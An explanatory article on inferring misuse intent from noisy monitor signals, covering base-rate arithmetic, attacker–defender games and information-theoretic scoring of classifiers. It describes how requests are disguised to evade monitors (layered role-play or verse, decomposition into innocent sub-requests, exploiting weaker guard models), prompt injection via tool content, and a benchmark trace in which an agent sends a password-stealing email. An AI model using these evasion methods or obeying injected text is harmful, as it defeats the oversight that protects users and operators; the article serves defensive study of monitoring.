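# Inferring an attacker's intent from noisy signals, and how disguise weakens those signals

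## What does a defender see when it cannot see intent?

Inferring intent from noisy signals is an old problem in computer security and a newer one in AI safety. Here, the defender is a company that runs an AI model, either as a chatbot or as an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker is a user who wants the model's help with something the defender would refuse if it knew the purpose. The defender never directly observes a user's intent, meaning what the user is trying to achieve, so it has to judge whether the user means harm from only what the user types and does.

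A defender that cannot see intent works from proxies, which are observable signs that stand in for intent, such as a classifier's score, a rule that fires, or a log of actions. A proxy is noisy because people with different aims can produce the same sign, and people with the same aim can produce different ones. Attackers can deliberately add to the noise through obfuscation, which means changing how a request looks while keeping it useful for the same aim. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the contest as a game between attacker and defender. It describes how the proxy weakens in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing the proxy reduces the defender's uncertainty about intent.

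### The same words from different people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. The person could be a nurse on a ward, a student preparing for an exam, or a poisoner who wants to know what dose to exceed. If all three type the same sentence, a system that reads only that sentence has to treat them alike, however capable it is. The most it can learn from the text is what share of the people who send that sentence mean harm.

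Security researchers call such requests dual-use. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is ordinary immunology but could also be one step in work on a virus that evades immunity. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) uses a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which might come from someone preparing a holiday display or someone building explosives. A defender that must either answer or refuse will misjudge some of these people. Wybitul calls it over-refusal when a legitimate user is refused and under-refusal when an attacker gets an answer.

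Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, uses a thought experiment in which 1,000 different users send the same message asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or worried about safety, but a few may not be. Claude's reply is then closer to a policy than to a judgment of one person, and the right policy depends on how much harm the answer could do as well as on how many senders have bad motives. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer, but it can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad motives, because those tasks could do little harm.

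Text still provides some evidence of intent. Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who adds that the knife is for killing a sister. Asking for step-by-step instructions for making a gas also suggests harmful intent more strongly than asking what to avoid. But an attacker chooses the wording, and can leave out an incriminating clause or add a reassuring one.

Anthropic accepts that Claude usually cannot check a user's claim to be a nurse, for example, but holds that even an unverified reason can make a benign reading more or less likely. Wybitul is more pessimistic because context that comes only from the user is easy to fabricate. The two positions are compatible. A claim shifts the odds only to the extent that honest people make it more often than liars do, and a claim that anyone can type will become weaker evidence once attackers learn that it works.

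### What the defender can observe

Wu and colleagues name three kinds of proxy: classifier outputs, heuristics and audit traces. A monitor, meaning any system that reads an interaction and flags suspected misuse, may use one or all three.

A classifier turns text into a score or a label. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) have monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, average several ratings, and raise a flag when the average reaches a threshold that the defender picks. One common design is the guard model, a language model that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The score measures how closely the text resembles what the model has learned to label harmful, so it is only indirect evidence about the user. Some of the noise comes from the policy. Pramod and colleagues point out that guard models are often tied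 to their own list of harm categories, and the ones they tested had no category for an attack that arrives through a tool. The filter's size can add more noise. Companies want a filter that adds little delay, so it is sometimes weaker than the model it protects. Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap by writing things that the larger model can interpret and the smaller one cannot.

Heuristics are simpler, hand-written rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a cap on how many requests one account may send in an hour. A rule records only whether its condition was met. A rule that flags the name of a poison will flag toxicologists and crime novelists as well as poisoners, and it will miss a poisoner who calls the poison something else. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes the same tradeoff in signature detection, the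 computer-security version of these rules: it catches known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

An audit trace, the sequence of messages, tool calls and results, is the fullest of these records. A monitor or a person can read it during the interaction or afterwards. In one trace from the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A reader who stopped at message 14 would have seen a draft that a company's security trainer might also have requested. So actions can be dual-use too, though the later ones in this trace are much harder to explain innocently.

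Traces have two further sources of noise. The first is volume. Axelsson estimated that a small office with a couple of dozen computer users would generate a million audit records a day, of which perhaps twenty would come from an intrusion. The second is text written by strangers. An agent reads web pages and emails, and some may contain instructions planted for it to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the trace shows it doing something harmful in the session of a user who didn't want that, so even an accurate trace can mislead a defender about who intended the harm.

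The three kinds also overlap in practice. Defenders don't read a million records by hand, so they usually interpret the trace with a classifier or a rule, whose errors add to the ambiguity of the trace.

### Ways of disguising a request

Attackers can weaken these signs in several ways, and what a monitor can still detect depends on which one they use. As a harmless example, suppose a service forbids help with baking, and a user wants to bake a chocolate cake.

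- **Paraphrase** rewords the request and keeps its meaning. The user asks for "a method for making a cocoa sponge".
- **Composition** layers several disguising styles in one request. The user asks for a fairy tale in which a baker recites the method in verse. That is two layers, story and verse, so the number of layers, k, is 2.
- **Decomposition** splits the task into parts that each look innocent. The user asks in one message what baking powder does, in another how hot an oven should be for a batter, and in a third how to melt chocolate without burning it.

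Wu and colleagues call the styles skills, and their examples include metaphor, allegory and role-play. They list paraphrasing among the reasons more layers should make a proxy less informative, which treats it as part of composition. It is better to separate the two. A reworded request is still plainly a request for a cake, so rewording does not weaken the signal for a monitor that recognises meaning. The fairy tale, however, surrounds the request with material that belongs to another genre.

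Decomposition works differently because no single message contains the aim. Pramod and colleagues define it as using sub-requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none achieves it alone. Their harmful tasks are split into three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. A stateless monitor, which judges each message alone, could classify every sub-request correctly and flag nothing. A stateful monitor carries information forward from earlier messages, so it can at least consider the sub-requests together.

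### Counting the errors

To compare monitors, researchers need numbers for how often they are right. The following example is invented, but its figures are easy to work with. One conversation in every 1,000 is misuse. A classifier reads each conversation and flags 90% of the misuse and 1% of the benign traffic. In 100,000 conversations the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
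|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 1%. That 1% is plausible, since Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5% of queries wrongly refused for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 0.1%.

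Of this classifier's 1,089 flags, 999, or about eleven in twelve, fall on innocent conversations, though most people expect a flag to mean that the user is probably up to something. A flagged conversation is about 83 times as likely to be misuse as one drawn at random, but because only one in a thousand conversations is misuse, that raises the probability to only 8.3%. Axelsson called overlooking this low starting rate the base-rate fallacy, and showed that for rare events the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. In the running example, catching every case of misuse would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct while still catching 90% of misuse, the defender would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

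In Axelsson's hypothetical office, intrusions were even rarer, at two per 100,000 events. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 benign events, a third of its alarms would still be false. He judged from studies of control rooms in power stations and mills that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

The base rate also explains why good results on a benchmark can mislead. Misuse is rare in real traffic, but a test set needs many examples of it. In the main decomposition set of Pramod and colleagues, 582 of 1,165 traces are harmful. On an even split like that, 99% of the example classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 8% on real traffic, even though its two error rates are the same. To avoid measures that change with the mix of cases, Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor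 catches while its false-positive rate stays under 10%. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but a 10% rate would be very loose for a live service. In the example's traffic, it would flag 9,990 innocent conversations, while only 100 conversations are harmful.

Both error rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The rates in the example only roughly determine the AUC. If the classifier reports only flagged or not flagged, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.945. If it reports a finer score, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.891 to 0.999, depending on how it ranks the cases on each side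 of the threshold. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so eleven in twelve flags can be wrong even when the AUC is near 0.95.

### Intrusion logs and spam

Defenders met this problem decades before language models. In 1980, James P. Anderson proposed in a report that audit records could expose the misuse of computers. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter from 2000, treats Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) as foundational. Denning's model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new audit records with it, and reports departures. It therefore uses unusual behaviour as an imperfect proxy for bad intent. It can flag an accountant who works through the night before a tax deadline, and it may miss an employee who abuses access he legitimately holds, just as a poisoner can ask the same question as a nurse. Axelsson adds that an attacker can shift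 the profile by accustoming the system to his illegitimate activity until it counts as normal.

In spam filtering, the opponent reacts to the filter. Early filters weighed the words in an email, so spammers inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, then changed tricks when the filters adapted. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game in which each change to a message has a drawback for the spammer, who stops when the drawbacks outweigh the gain from getting through. He will not disguise an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A later paper with the same title (2018) similarly describes fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones, which is a form of decomposition. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the drawbacks the other faces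 and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called that perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

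## How is hidden intent modelled as a game?

To model this contest as a game, a researcher has to specify who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and what each player wants. The usual way to model what the defender can't see comes from John Harsanyi. As Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) explain in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, he imagined that "nature", a player with no aims of its own, moves first. Nature draws the user's type at random, which here is the user's intent, harmful or benign.

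The user knows which type was drawn and chooses an action based on it. The defender sees only a signal that depends on the action, updates its belief about the user's type by Bayes' rule, and then chooses whether to answer, refuse or investigate. A game with private types is called a Bayesian game.

### Working one update

In the service from the earlier example, one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, and a classifier flags 90% of misuse and 1% of benign traffic. Suppose also that half of attackers and one in ten benign users ask for step-by-step instructions.

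Before reading the conversation, the defender puts the odds of misuse at 1 to 999. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much more often attackers produce a signal than benign users do. A request for steps is five times as common among attackers, so it raises the odds to 5 to 999, a probability of 0.5%. The classifier then flags the conversation. If its error rates are the same whether or not the user asked for steps, the flag multiplies the odds by 90, to 450 to 999, a probability of 31%.

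The calculation depends on an assumption about how attackers behave, and attackers can change their behaviour. If they start asking for steps only as often as everyone else, the defender learns nothing from the request. The defender's belief after a flag is then back at 8.3%, even though the classifier is as good as before.

Signalling games are the simplest Bayesian games in which this can happen. A sender who knows the type picks a message, and a receiver reads it and acts. Pawlick and colleagues add a detector that is more likely to raise an alarm when the message is deceptive than when it is honest. The receiver updates on the message and then on the alarm, as above. In their pooling equilibrium, both types send each message equally often, so the receiver can learn about the type only from the alarm. In a separating equilibrium, the types send opposite messages, so the receiver learns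 the type for certain.

Pawlick and colleagues prove that their game has no separating equilibrium. They assume that both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong. This assumption suits their application, in which network defenders set up decoy machines, better than it suits a chatbot, where a nurse wants the system to recognise her as a nurse. But separation also fails for chatbots when attackers can say anything honest users can, because attackers would copy any phrase that reliably marked out honest users. Pawlick and colleagues also show that detectors with high true-positive rates encourage more honest messages than detectors with low false-positive rates, so tuning a detector in their game changes how many senders lie as well as how many liars the receiver catches.

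### Beliefs over many steps

A conversation or an intrusion produces many signals, and the defender can act after each one. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker receives a noisy observation of a hidden state at each step and acts on a belief about that state. Because the state can change between steps, the decision-maker updates the belief by first predicting how the state may have changed, then reweighting the possible states by how well each explains the new observation.

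Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, apply this model to an AI agent that retrieves documents and calls tools. The hidden part of the state is the intent, benign or malicious, behind what the agent is handling. At each of five checkpoints, a separate language model approves the item, cleans it up or refuses it. An exact belief would have to cover every possible document, tool setting and plan, which is far too many, so the checking model keeps a short written summary of its belief and revises it at each checkpoint. *Robust Critics* (2026) takes a similar approach to long conversations, using a language model to propose several hypotheses about what the other party wants and a second component to score them.

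Memory can't hurt an ideal defender, since the defender can always ignore what it remembers. Singh and colleagues point out that memory strictly helps when two histories end in the same observation but imply different intents. For example, on the service that forbids baking, a question about oven temperature is stronger evidence of intent to bake when it follows a question about baking powder than when it follows one about drying herbs.

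They also show that later checks add nothing if the same memoryless filter reads the same item at several checkpoints and reacts identically each time. In the running example, multiplying the odds again after a second flag would raise the belief from 8.3% to 89%, which is correct if the classifier's errors are independent. If the second flag merely repeats the first, the belief should stay at 8.3%.

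The guarantee about memory covers exact beliefs, and a written summary only approximates them. The summary still helped in practice, since the success rate of attacks through poisoned documents rose by 26.4 percentage points when Singh and colleagues removed it.

Intent can also change while the defender watches. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) sorts employees into four types (loyal, negligent, disgruntled and malicious) and lets them move between types. Monitors can't observe an employee's type and see only logs, such as file access and email. In this model, sustained interventions against employees make them more inclined to take risks, so intervening against someone wrongly suspected can help turn them into a threat.

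### Intrusion alerts as the noisy signal

A POMDP has one decision-maker, so an attacker appears in it only as part of the environment, with a fixed strategy. If the attacker also makes decisions and adapts to the defender, the model becomes a partially observed stochastic game. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) builds such a game for a company network and fits it to measurements.

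While the game lasts, the hidden state has two possible values, intrusion or no intrusion. The attacker chooses when to begin and when to leave. Every 30 seconds the defender sees the total number of alerts from an intrusion detection system, weighted by priority. The defender can then wait or take the next of seven countermeasures, which range from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway for everybody. The attacker sees everything the defender sees and also knows the true state, which is a worst case for the defender.

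Alerts are noisy because ordinary clients set them off too. Hammar and Stadler ran a 31-device replica of the network and recorded 23,000 time-steps. Most alert totals fell between 0 and 1,000, whether or not there was an intrusion. Much larger totals were rare except during intrusions. A low total is therefore weak evidence either way, while a very high one is strong evidence of an intrusion.

To update its belief, the defender combines its previous belief with the chance that the attacker has just started or stopped and how likely the new alert total is in each state. The chance of starting or stopping comes from the attacker's strategy, so the defender has to assume a strategy before it can interpret an alert.

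Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a best response in which it takes each countermeasure once its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. The thresholds rise as countermeasures run out, so blocking every client requires the strongest belief. The proof assumes that higher alert totals are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was almost always true in their measurements.

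The game penalises the defender for acting when no intrusion is under way and for every step that an intrusion continues, and rewards it for acting during one. Without the penalty for false alarms, the defender could simply block everyone at the start. One of the fixed rules tested came close to this by acting on any alert. It tended to use up its countermeasures before an intrusion had begun, and it blocked more client traffic than any other strategy.

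Intrusions lasted two time-steps on average against the defence strategy learned by playing an adapting attacker, compared with three against a rule based on Snort, a widely used detection system. Both fixed rules in the comparison got worse as the attacker adapted. The defender's expected outcome was worst when it thought the chance of an intrusion was about 25%. Hammar and Stadler suggest that an attacker benefits when the defender is uncertain, but not when the defender is suspicious enough to act before the attack starts.

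These results come from a replica, since testing on a live network would have been unsafe. The attacker chooses only when to attack, and during an intrusion it draws commands at random from a fixed list, so it can't make its alerts look more like those of ordinary clients.

### A game about disguise

Wu and colleagues give the attacker that missing choice and drop the timing. One round of their base game goes like this:

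1. The attacker draws an intent i, with probability p(i).
2. The attacker picks a composition s of exactly k skills. Order doesn't matter, so ten skills allow 10 compositions when k is 1 and 45 when k is 2. The set of them is S^(k), and |S^(k)| is its size.
3. A generator turns the intent and the composition into a prompt.
4. The defender's model writes a response.
5. A filter reads the prompt and the response, and either blocks the request or lets it through. The attacker scores 0 if the filter blocks it and 1 otherwise.

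The defender can't see the intent, but no player in this game updates a belief. The game replaces inference with a single number, the effective accuracy a(i, s), which is the probability that the defence stops intent i in disguise s, whether through the filter, the model's own refusals or anything else. Only an extended version includes a noisy proxy, and it assumes that the proxy becomes less informative as layers are added.

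The defender raises its accuracy by spending effort. Let r(i, s) be the effort it spends on intent i in disguise s. Some of this effort may carry over to other disguises, and the transfer matrix T records how much. T(t→s) is the protection against disguise s that one unit of effort on disguise t provides. Then

a(i, s) = min{1, the sum over all t of T(t→s) × r(i, t)}.

Total effort can't exceed a budget c, which stands for training costs, computing power, delay and other limits. Effort spent learning to detect an intent in one disguise can help detect the same intent in another disguise, but it never helps detect a different intent. In this game, learning to spot fraud written in verse doesn't help to spot threats written in verse.

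The defender commits to an allocation. For each intent, a "best-response attacker" then uses the disguise that makes the defender's inference least accurate. Wu and colleagues prove that attackers who always use one disguise, or who search for a good one by trial and error, can't do better. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it makes the best-response attacker a useful upper bound on how well real attackers can do.

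### Deriving the equilibrium

Wu and colleagues solve the game for the case where no effort carries over, so that a(i, s) = r(i, s). The attacker always picks the least protected disguise of an intent, so the defender does best to spread a given amount of effort on that intent evenly over all |S^(k)| disguises.

That leaves the split between intents. A unit of effort on intent i, spread evenly, stops a further p(i)/|S^(k)| of all attacks. This is largest for the most probable intent, so the whole budget goes there. Full coverage of one intent takes |S^(k)| units, and the game assumes that c is no larger than that. The share of attacks that get through is therefore

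J* = 1 − (c / |S^(k)|) × max p(i).

This example has ten skills, a budget of 10 and five equally likely intents, so max p(i) is 0.2. The third column below gives J*. The last column gives J* if each unit of effort on one disguise also provides a tenth of a unit of protection against every other disguise, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Layers, k | Possible disguises | J*, no transfer | J*, 10% transfer |
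|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.956 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.983 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.990 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.992 | 0.793 |

Layering accounts for little of the attacker's success in the no-transfer column. With one layer, the budget fully covers one intent in all ten disguises and leaves nothing for the other four intents, so 80% of attacks already get through. Stopping every attack would take 50 units of effort with one layer and 600 with three.

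The attacker can get this result without knowing the defender's weak points. If it picks a disguise at random, at least a fraction J* of attacks get through, however the defender spends its budget. Lowd and Meek's objection to models in which attackers know the filter perfectly therefore does not undermine the conclusion in this case.

For a given budget and number of disguises, J* is highest when all intents are equally likely, because max p(i) is then at its minimum. In the one-layer example, a hundred equally likely intents would raise J* from 0.80 to 0.99. When one intent is more likely than the rest, the defender's best strategy under the formula is to ignore all the others, which would be reckless for a real service. This result follows from a payoff that simply adds up attacks. Wu and colleagues include each intent's importance to the attacker in p(i), so "most likely" partly means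 "most valued".

An earlier version of the game, in *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025), used the sum of the squares of p(i) where the 2026 version uses max p(i). Its defender split the budget between intents in proportion to their probability, which is not the best split. Suppose three intents have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the budget can fully cover one of them. The proportional split lets 62% of attacks through, while putting the whole budget on the most likely intent lets 50% through. The old formula therefore overstated the attacker's success, except when all intents are equally likely and the two formulas agree.

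### How much depends on transfer

Wu and colleagues checked the 2026 formula with simulations in which the defender adjusted its allocation over 12,000 steps, and the attacker's success settled near the predicted value. Like the formula, the simulations assumed no transfer, so they confirm the algebra but don't test whether that assumption fits real defences.

Taken literally, the assumption means that a defender who can catch a harmful request in a poem has learned nothing about catching it in a haiku. Both are among the ten skills Wu and colleagues used in their experiments. Layered disguises also overlap, since each skill appears in 36 of the 120 three-layer compositions. A defender who got better at reading poetry would probably get somewhat better at catching requests hidden in all 36.

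With three layers, even modest transfer cuts the share of attacks that get through from 98% to 79%, as the last column of the table shows. More importantly, adding disguises no longer pushes the share towards 100%. At a constant 10% transfer, it can't pass 80%, however many disguises there are. If transfer were complete, the number of disguises would not matter, and ten units of effort would be more than enough to block all five intents.

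The extended version of the game does allow transfer, within limits. It assumes that effort on a disguise always helps somewhat against that same disguise, and that the total protection against any one disguise, from effort on it and on all the others, is at most some finite number L. As written, this doesn't exclude "defend once, cover everything" outcomes, though Wu and colleagues say it does, because it limits the total protection against each disguise but not the total protection one kind of effort can provide. Suppose effort on one particular disguise protected fully against all the others, while effort on any other disguise protected only against itself. The total for each disguise would be at most 2, so the assumption would hold with L = 2, yet a single unit of effort would still cover every disguise of an intent.

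Capping the total protection each unit of effort can provide would fix this. If the cap is L units, the attacker's success is at least 1 − (cL / |S^(k)|) × max p(i). The number of disguises matters again, but the defender's budget is effectively up to L times as large. Whether the equilibrium is alarming depends on how large L is for real filters, which has to be measured by experiment.

The 2025 paper acknowledged that learning to catch one disguise can make a defence worse at catching another. The 2026 version can represent learning that helps against other disguises but not learning that hurts, because the entries of the matrix T can't be negative.

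### What a larger budget buys

In the extended game, Wu and colleagues also prove that the best achievable protection is a concave function of the budget c, meaning that an extra unit of budget never adds more protection than the unit before it. Their proof averages the best plans for two different budgets. The resulting plan uses the average of the two budgets and protects at least as well as the average of the protection the two plans give. The proof treats the importance of each disguise as fixed, but the conclusion also holds when attackers switch to the weakest disguise.

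Wu and colleagues call this diminishing returns and offer it as an explanation for "safety plateaus" in deployed systems. But concavity also allows constant returns, since a straight line is concave. In the example with five equally likely intents, three layers and no transfer, each unit of budget lowers the attacker's success by 0.17 percentage points until the 600th, when nothing gets through. Returns fall only when the defender has used up its best options, for instance when it has fully covered the most likely intent and has to turn to rarer ones. The theorem allows a plateau but doesn't establish where one begins, or that a defender will reach one before it has blocked nearly everything.

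### More layers do not always mean more disguises

The number of disguises rises with the number of layers, k, only until k reaches half the number of skills. With ten skills there are 252 disguises at five layers, 210 at six and 10 at nine, so by the formula, nine layers are no better for the attacker than one. At ten layers there is only one disguise, which is fewer than the budget. The formula then no longer applies, and the defender can block all five intents outright.

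This happens because the attacker must use exactly k layers. If they could use up to k layers, raising k would never reduce their options, and ten skills would give 1,023 disguises in all. Adding layers also doesn't lower the attacker's score in the base game, because any request that gets through scores 1 however garbled the answer is. The extended version drops that assumption.

### The missing benign users

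In the base game, the defender wants to stop every intent. No benign user, such as a nurse or student, ever sends a message, so blocking everything would be a perfect defence if the budget allowed it. The game accounts for harm to benign users only through this budget, which Wu and colleagues say represents, among other things, the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

A budget of effort represents false alarms poorly. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks across many disguises and intents at once, with no extra training or computing, but the allocation of effort doesn't account for the extra false alarms. J* is therefore not a forecast of how many attacks would get past a real service, where the defender can trade missed attacks against false alarms.

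The network and insider-threat models handle this better because they give the defender separate penalties for missed attacks and false alarms. In the running example, blocking every flagged conversation stops 90 cases of misuse and turns away 999 innocent users per 100,000 conversations. That is worthwhile only if missing one case of misuse is at least 11 times as bad as turning away one innocent user. It easily would be for a service that could help with a biological weapon, but not for one that gives out cake recipes.

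## How much does a noisy signal tell the defender?

A defender can set a threshold once it has decided how heavily to weigh missed misuse and false alarms. Those weights are hard to agree on and differ between services, so researchers also want a way to measure how informative the signal itself is. Mutual information is one such measure, and calculating it requires only probabilities.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

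Information theory starts from surprise. If an event has probability p, learning that it happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance gives three, and a certainty gives none. Entropy is the average surprise. Writing X for the user's intent,

H(X) = the sum over all intents x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)).

In the running example, one conversation in 1,000 is misuse. Learning that a conversation is misuse gives 9.97 bits, and learning that it is benign gives 0.0014 bits. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, is the entropy, 0.0114 bits.

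The number is tiny because the defender is nearly certain before reading anything. A list that marks each of 100,000 conversations as misuse or benign takes 100,000 bits uncompressed, but the best possible compression would reduce it to about 1,141 bits on average, because nearly every entry is the same.

Now let Y be the proxy, which here is the classifier's flag or the absence of one. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains once the defender knows Y, averaged over the values Y can take:

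H(X|Y) = the sum over all values y of p(y) × (the entropy of X when Y = y).

The classifier flags 90% of misuse and 1% of benign traffic, which gives these figures:

| | Share of conversations | Chance of misuse | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1.09% | 8.26% | 0.411 |
| No flag | 98.91% | 0.010% | 0.0015 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1% | 0.0060 |

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

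I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 0.01141 − 0.00595 = 0.00546 bits.

So the flag reveals about 0.0055 of the 0.0114 bits, or 48% of what there was to know.

In the first row of the table, a flag leaves the defender 36 times as uncertain as before, because "almost certainly benign" has become "probably benign, but perhaps not". Uncertainty still falls on average because, in the other 99% of conversations, the absence of a flag removes most of the little doubt there was. Mutual information, which measures the average reduction in uncertainty, is never negative, but a single observation can leave the defender less sure than before. In misuse monitoring, the observations that do this are the ones the defender most wants to see.

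### What a disguise removes

Suppose attackers disguise their requests in a way that reduces the share of misuse the classifier catches from 90% to 30%. Benign users behave as before, so the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier now flags 1,029, of which 30 are misuse. The share of flags that are correct falls from 8.3% to 2.9%, and the chance that an unflagged conversation is misuse rises sevenfold, from 0.010% to 0.071%.

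Repeating the calculation gives a conditional entropy of 0.01029 bits and a mutual information of 0.0011 bits. The classifier catches a third as much misuse as before, but its flag carries only a fifth as much information.

An approximation that works when misuse is rare explains the difference. Let B be the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

I(X;Y) ≈ B × [t × log₂(t/f) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − f))].

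The bracket is the average strength of the evidence, in bits, that one case of misuse produces. Before the disguise, nine in ten cases of misuse raise a flag, and each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, which is 6.5 bits. Afterward, three in ten raise a flag, and each flag multiplies the odds by 30, or 4.9 bits. The disguise therefore makes flags on misuse both rarer and less convincing. With the second term, which subtracts for misuse that raises no flag, the bracket is 5.5 bits before the disguise and 1.1 after it.

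### Scoring an intrusion detector

Is a detector that catches 80% of intrusions at a 10% false-positive rate better or worse than one that catches 90% at 20%? The rates alone don't settle it, as Gu, Fogla and colleagues point out in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006). The customary answer was to weigh the two errors by cost, but they considered the cost figures in security too subjective for an objective comparison. They proposed dividing mutual information by the entropy of the input:

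C_ID = I(X;Y) / H(X).

This "intrusion detection capability" is the fraction of the original uncertainty that the detector removes. It runs from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The classifier in the running example scores 0.48 before the disguise and 0.10 after it.

When attacks are rare, the score depends much more on false alarms than on missed attacks. Gu and colleagues consider a case where one event in 100,000 is an attack and the detector misclassifies 10% of attacks and 10% of normal events, which gives a score of 0.14. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

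This agrees with Axelsson's base-rate argument, first made in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He advised security staff to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, because a false-alarm rate given as a percentage of benign events doesn't show how many alarms there will be. He compared published test results with the needs of his hypothetical office and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real.

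The two ways of judging a detector can still disagree sharply. Suppose a detector in Axelsson's office catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one benign event in a thousand. It raises about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only 2% of its alarms are correct. Yet its capability score is 0.58, higher than the running example's. The score is fairly high because almost all events raise no alarm, and every one of those is certain to be benign.

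Something similar happened in an experiment that Gu and colleagues ran on web traffic. They compared Snort, which matches traffic against known attack patterns, with PAYL, which looks for packets with an unusual mix of bytes. They generated the attacks with a tool that tries to evade Snort, so disguise was part of the test. PAYL scored 0.033 and Snort 0.008, and Gu and colleagues concluded that PAYL performed better. Their error rates imply the following counts for ten million packets, of which about 102 belong to attacks:

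| | Attack packets caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYL | 11 | 7,000 | 1 in 650 |
| Snort | 1 | 7 | 1 in 7 |

Neither Snort nor PAYL is much use here, but someone who has to read the alarms would probably choose Snort. PAYL is better only if a person or a later filter can sort through thousands of alarms to find eleven.

The score still involves a judgment about costs, because the logarithm fixes in advance how heavily each kind of error counts, and that weighting may not suit the defender. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm is connected to a cost function, and they sketch a version with adjustable weights for defenders who have a good estimate of their costs. They present the plain score as a complement to cost analysis, which seems right.

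A follow-up from the same group, *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework*, distinguishes the information a detector loses when it reduces events to features from what it loses in classification. The same distinction applies to chatbots. Intent influences the text, the text determines the score, and the score determines the flag. By the data processing inequality, no step can restore information about intent that an earlier step lost, so a better classifier helps only when the text contains evidence that the current one discards.

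### How often a guess must be wrong

Fano's inequality connects bits to mistakes. Suppose the defender has to name the user's intent after seeing the proxy, and let Pe be the probability that it names the wrong one. With m possible intents,

H(X|Y) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe × log₂(m − 1),

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability q. The reasoning is short. Someone who knows the truth could correct the defender's guess in two steps, first saying whether it was wrong, which takes h(Pe) bits on average, and then, only if it was, saying which of the other m − 1 intents is the true one. Those two steps supply everything the defender was missing, so they must carry at least H(X|Y) bits.

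The inequality therefore gives a minimum for Pe that holds for any method of guessing. With five equally likely intents, as in the earlier game, the entropy is 2.32 bits, and a defender without a proxy guesses wrong 80% of the time. If a proxy reveals one bit, 1.32 bits remain, and by Fano's inequality the error rate is at least 25%, though there may be no method that gets it that low.

With only two intents, misuse and benign, the last term vanishes. For the classifier in the running example, the inequality then implies that the defender must be wrong about at least 0.048% of conversations. Disguise raises this minimum to 0.089%. The defender's actual error rate is 0.1% in both cases, because even a flagged conversation is more likely to be benign than not, so the best guess is always "benign". The flag therefore doesn't improve the defender's guesses, even though it reveals nearly half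 of the available information when there is no disguise.

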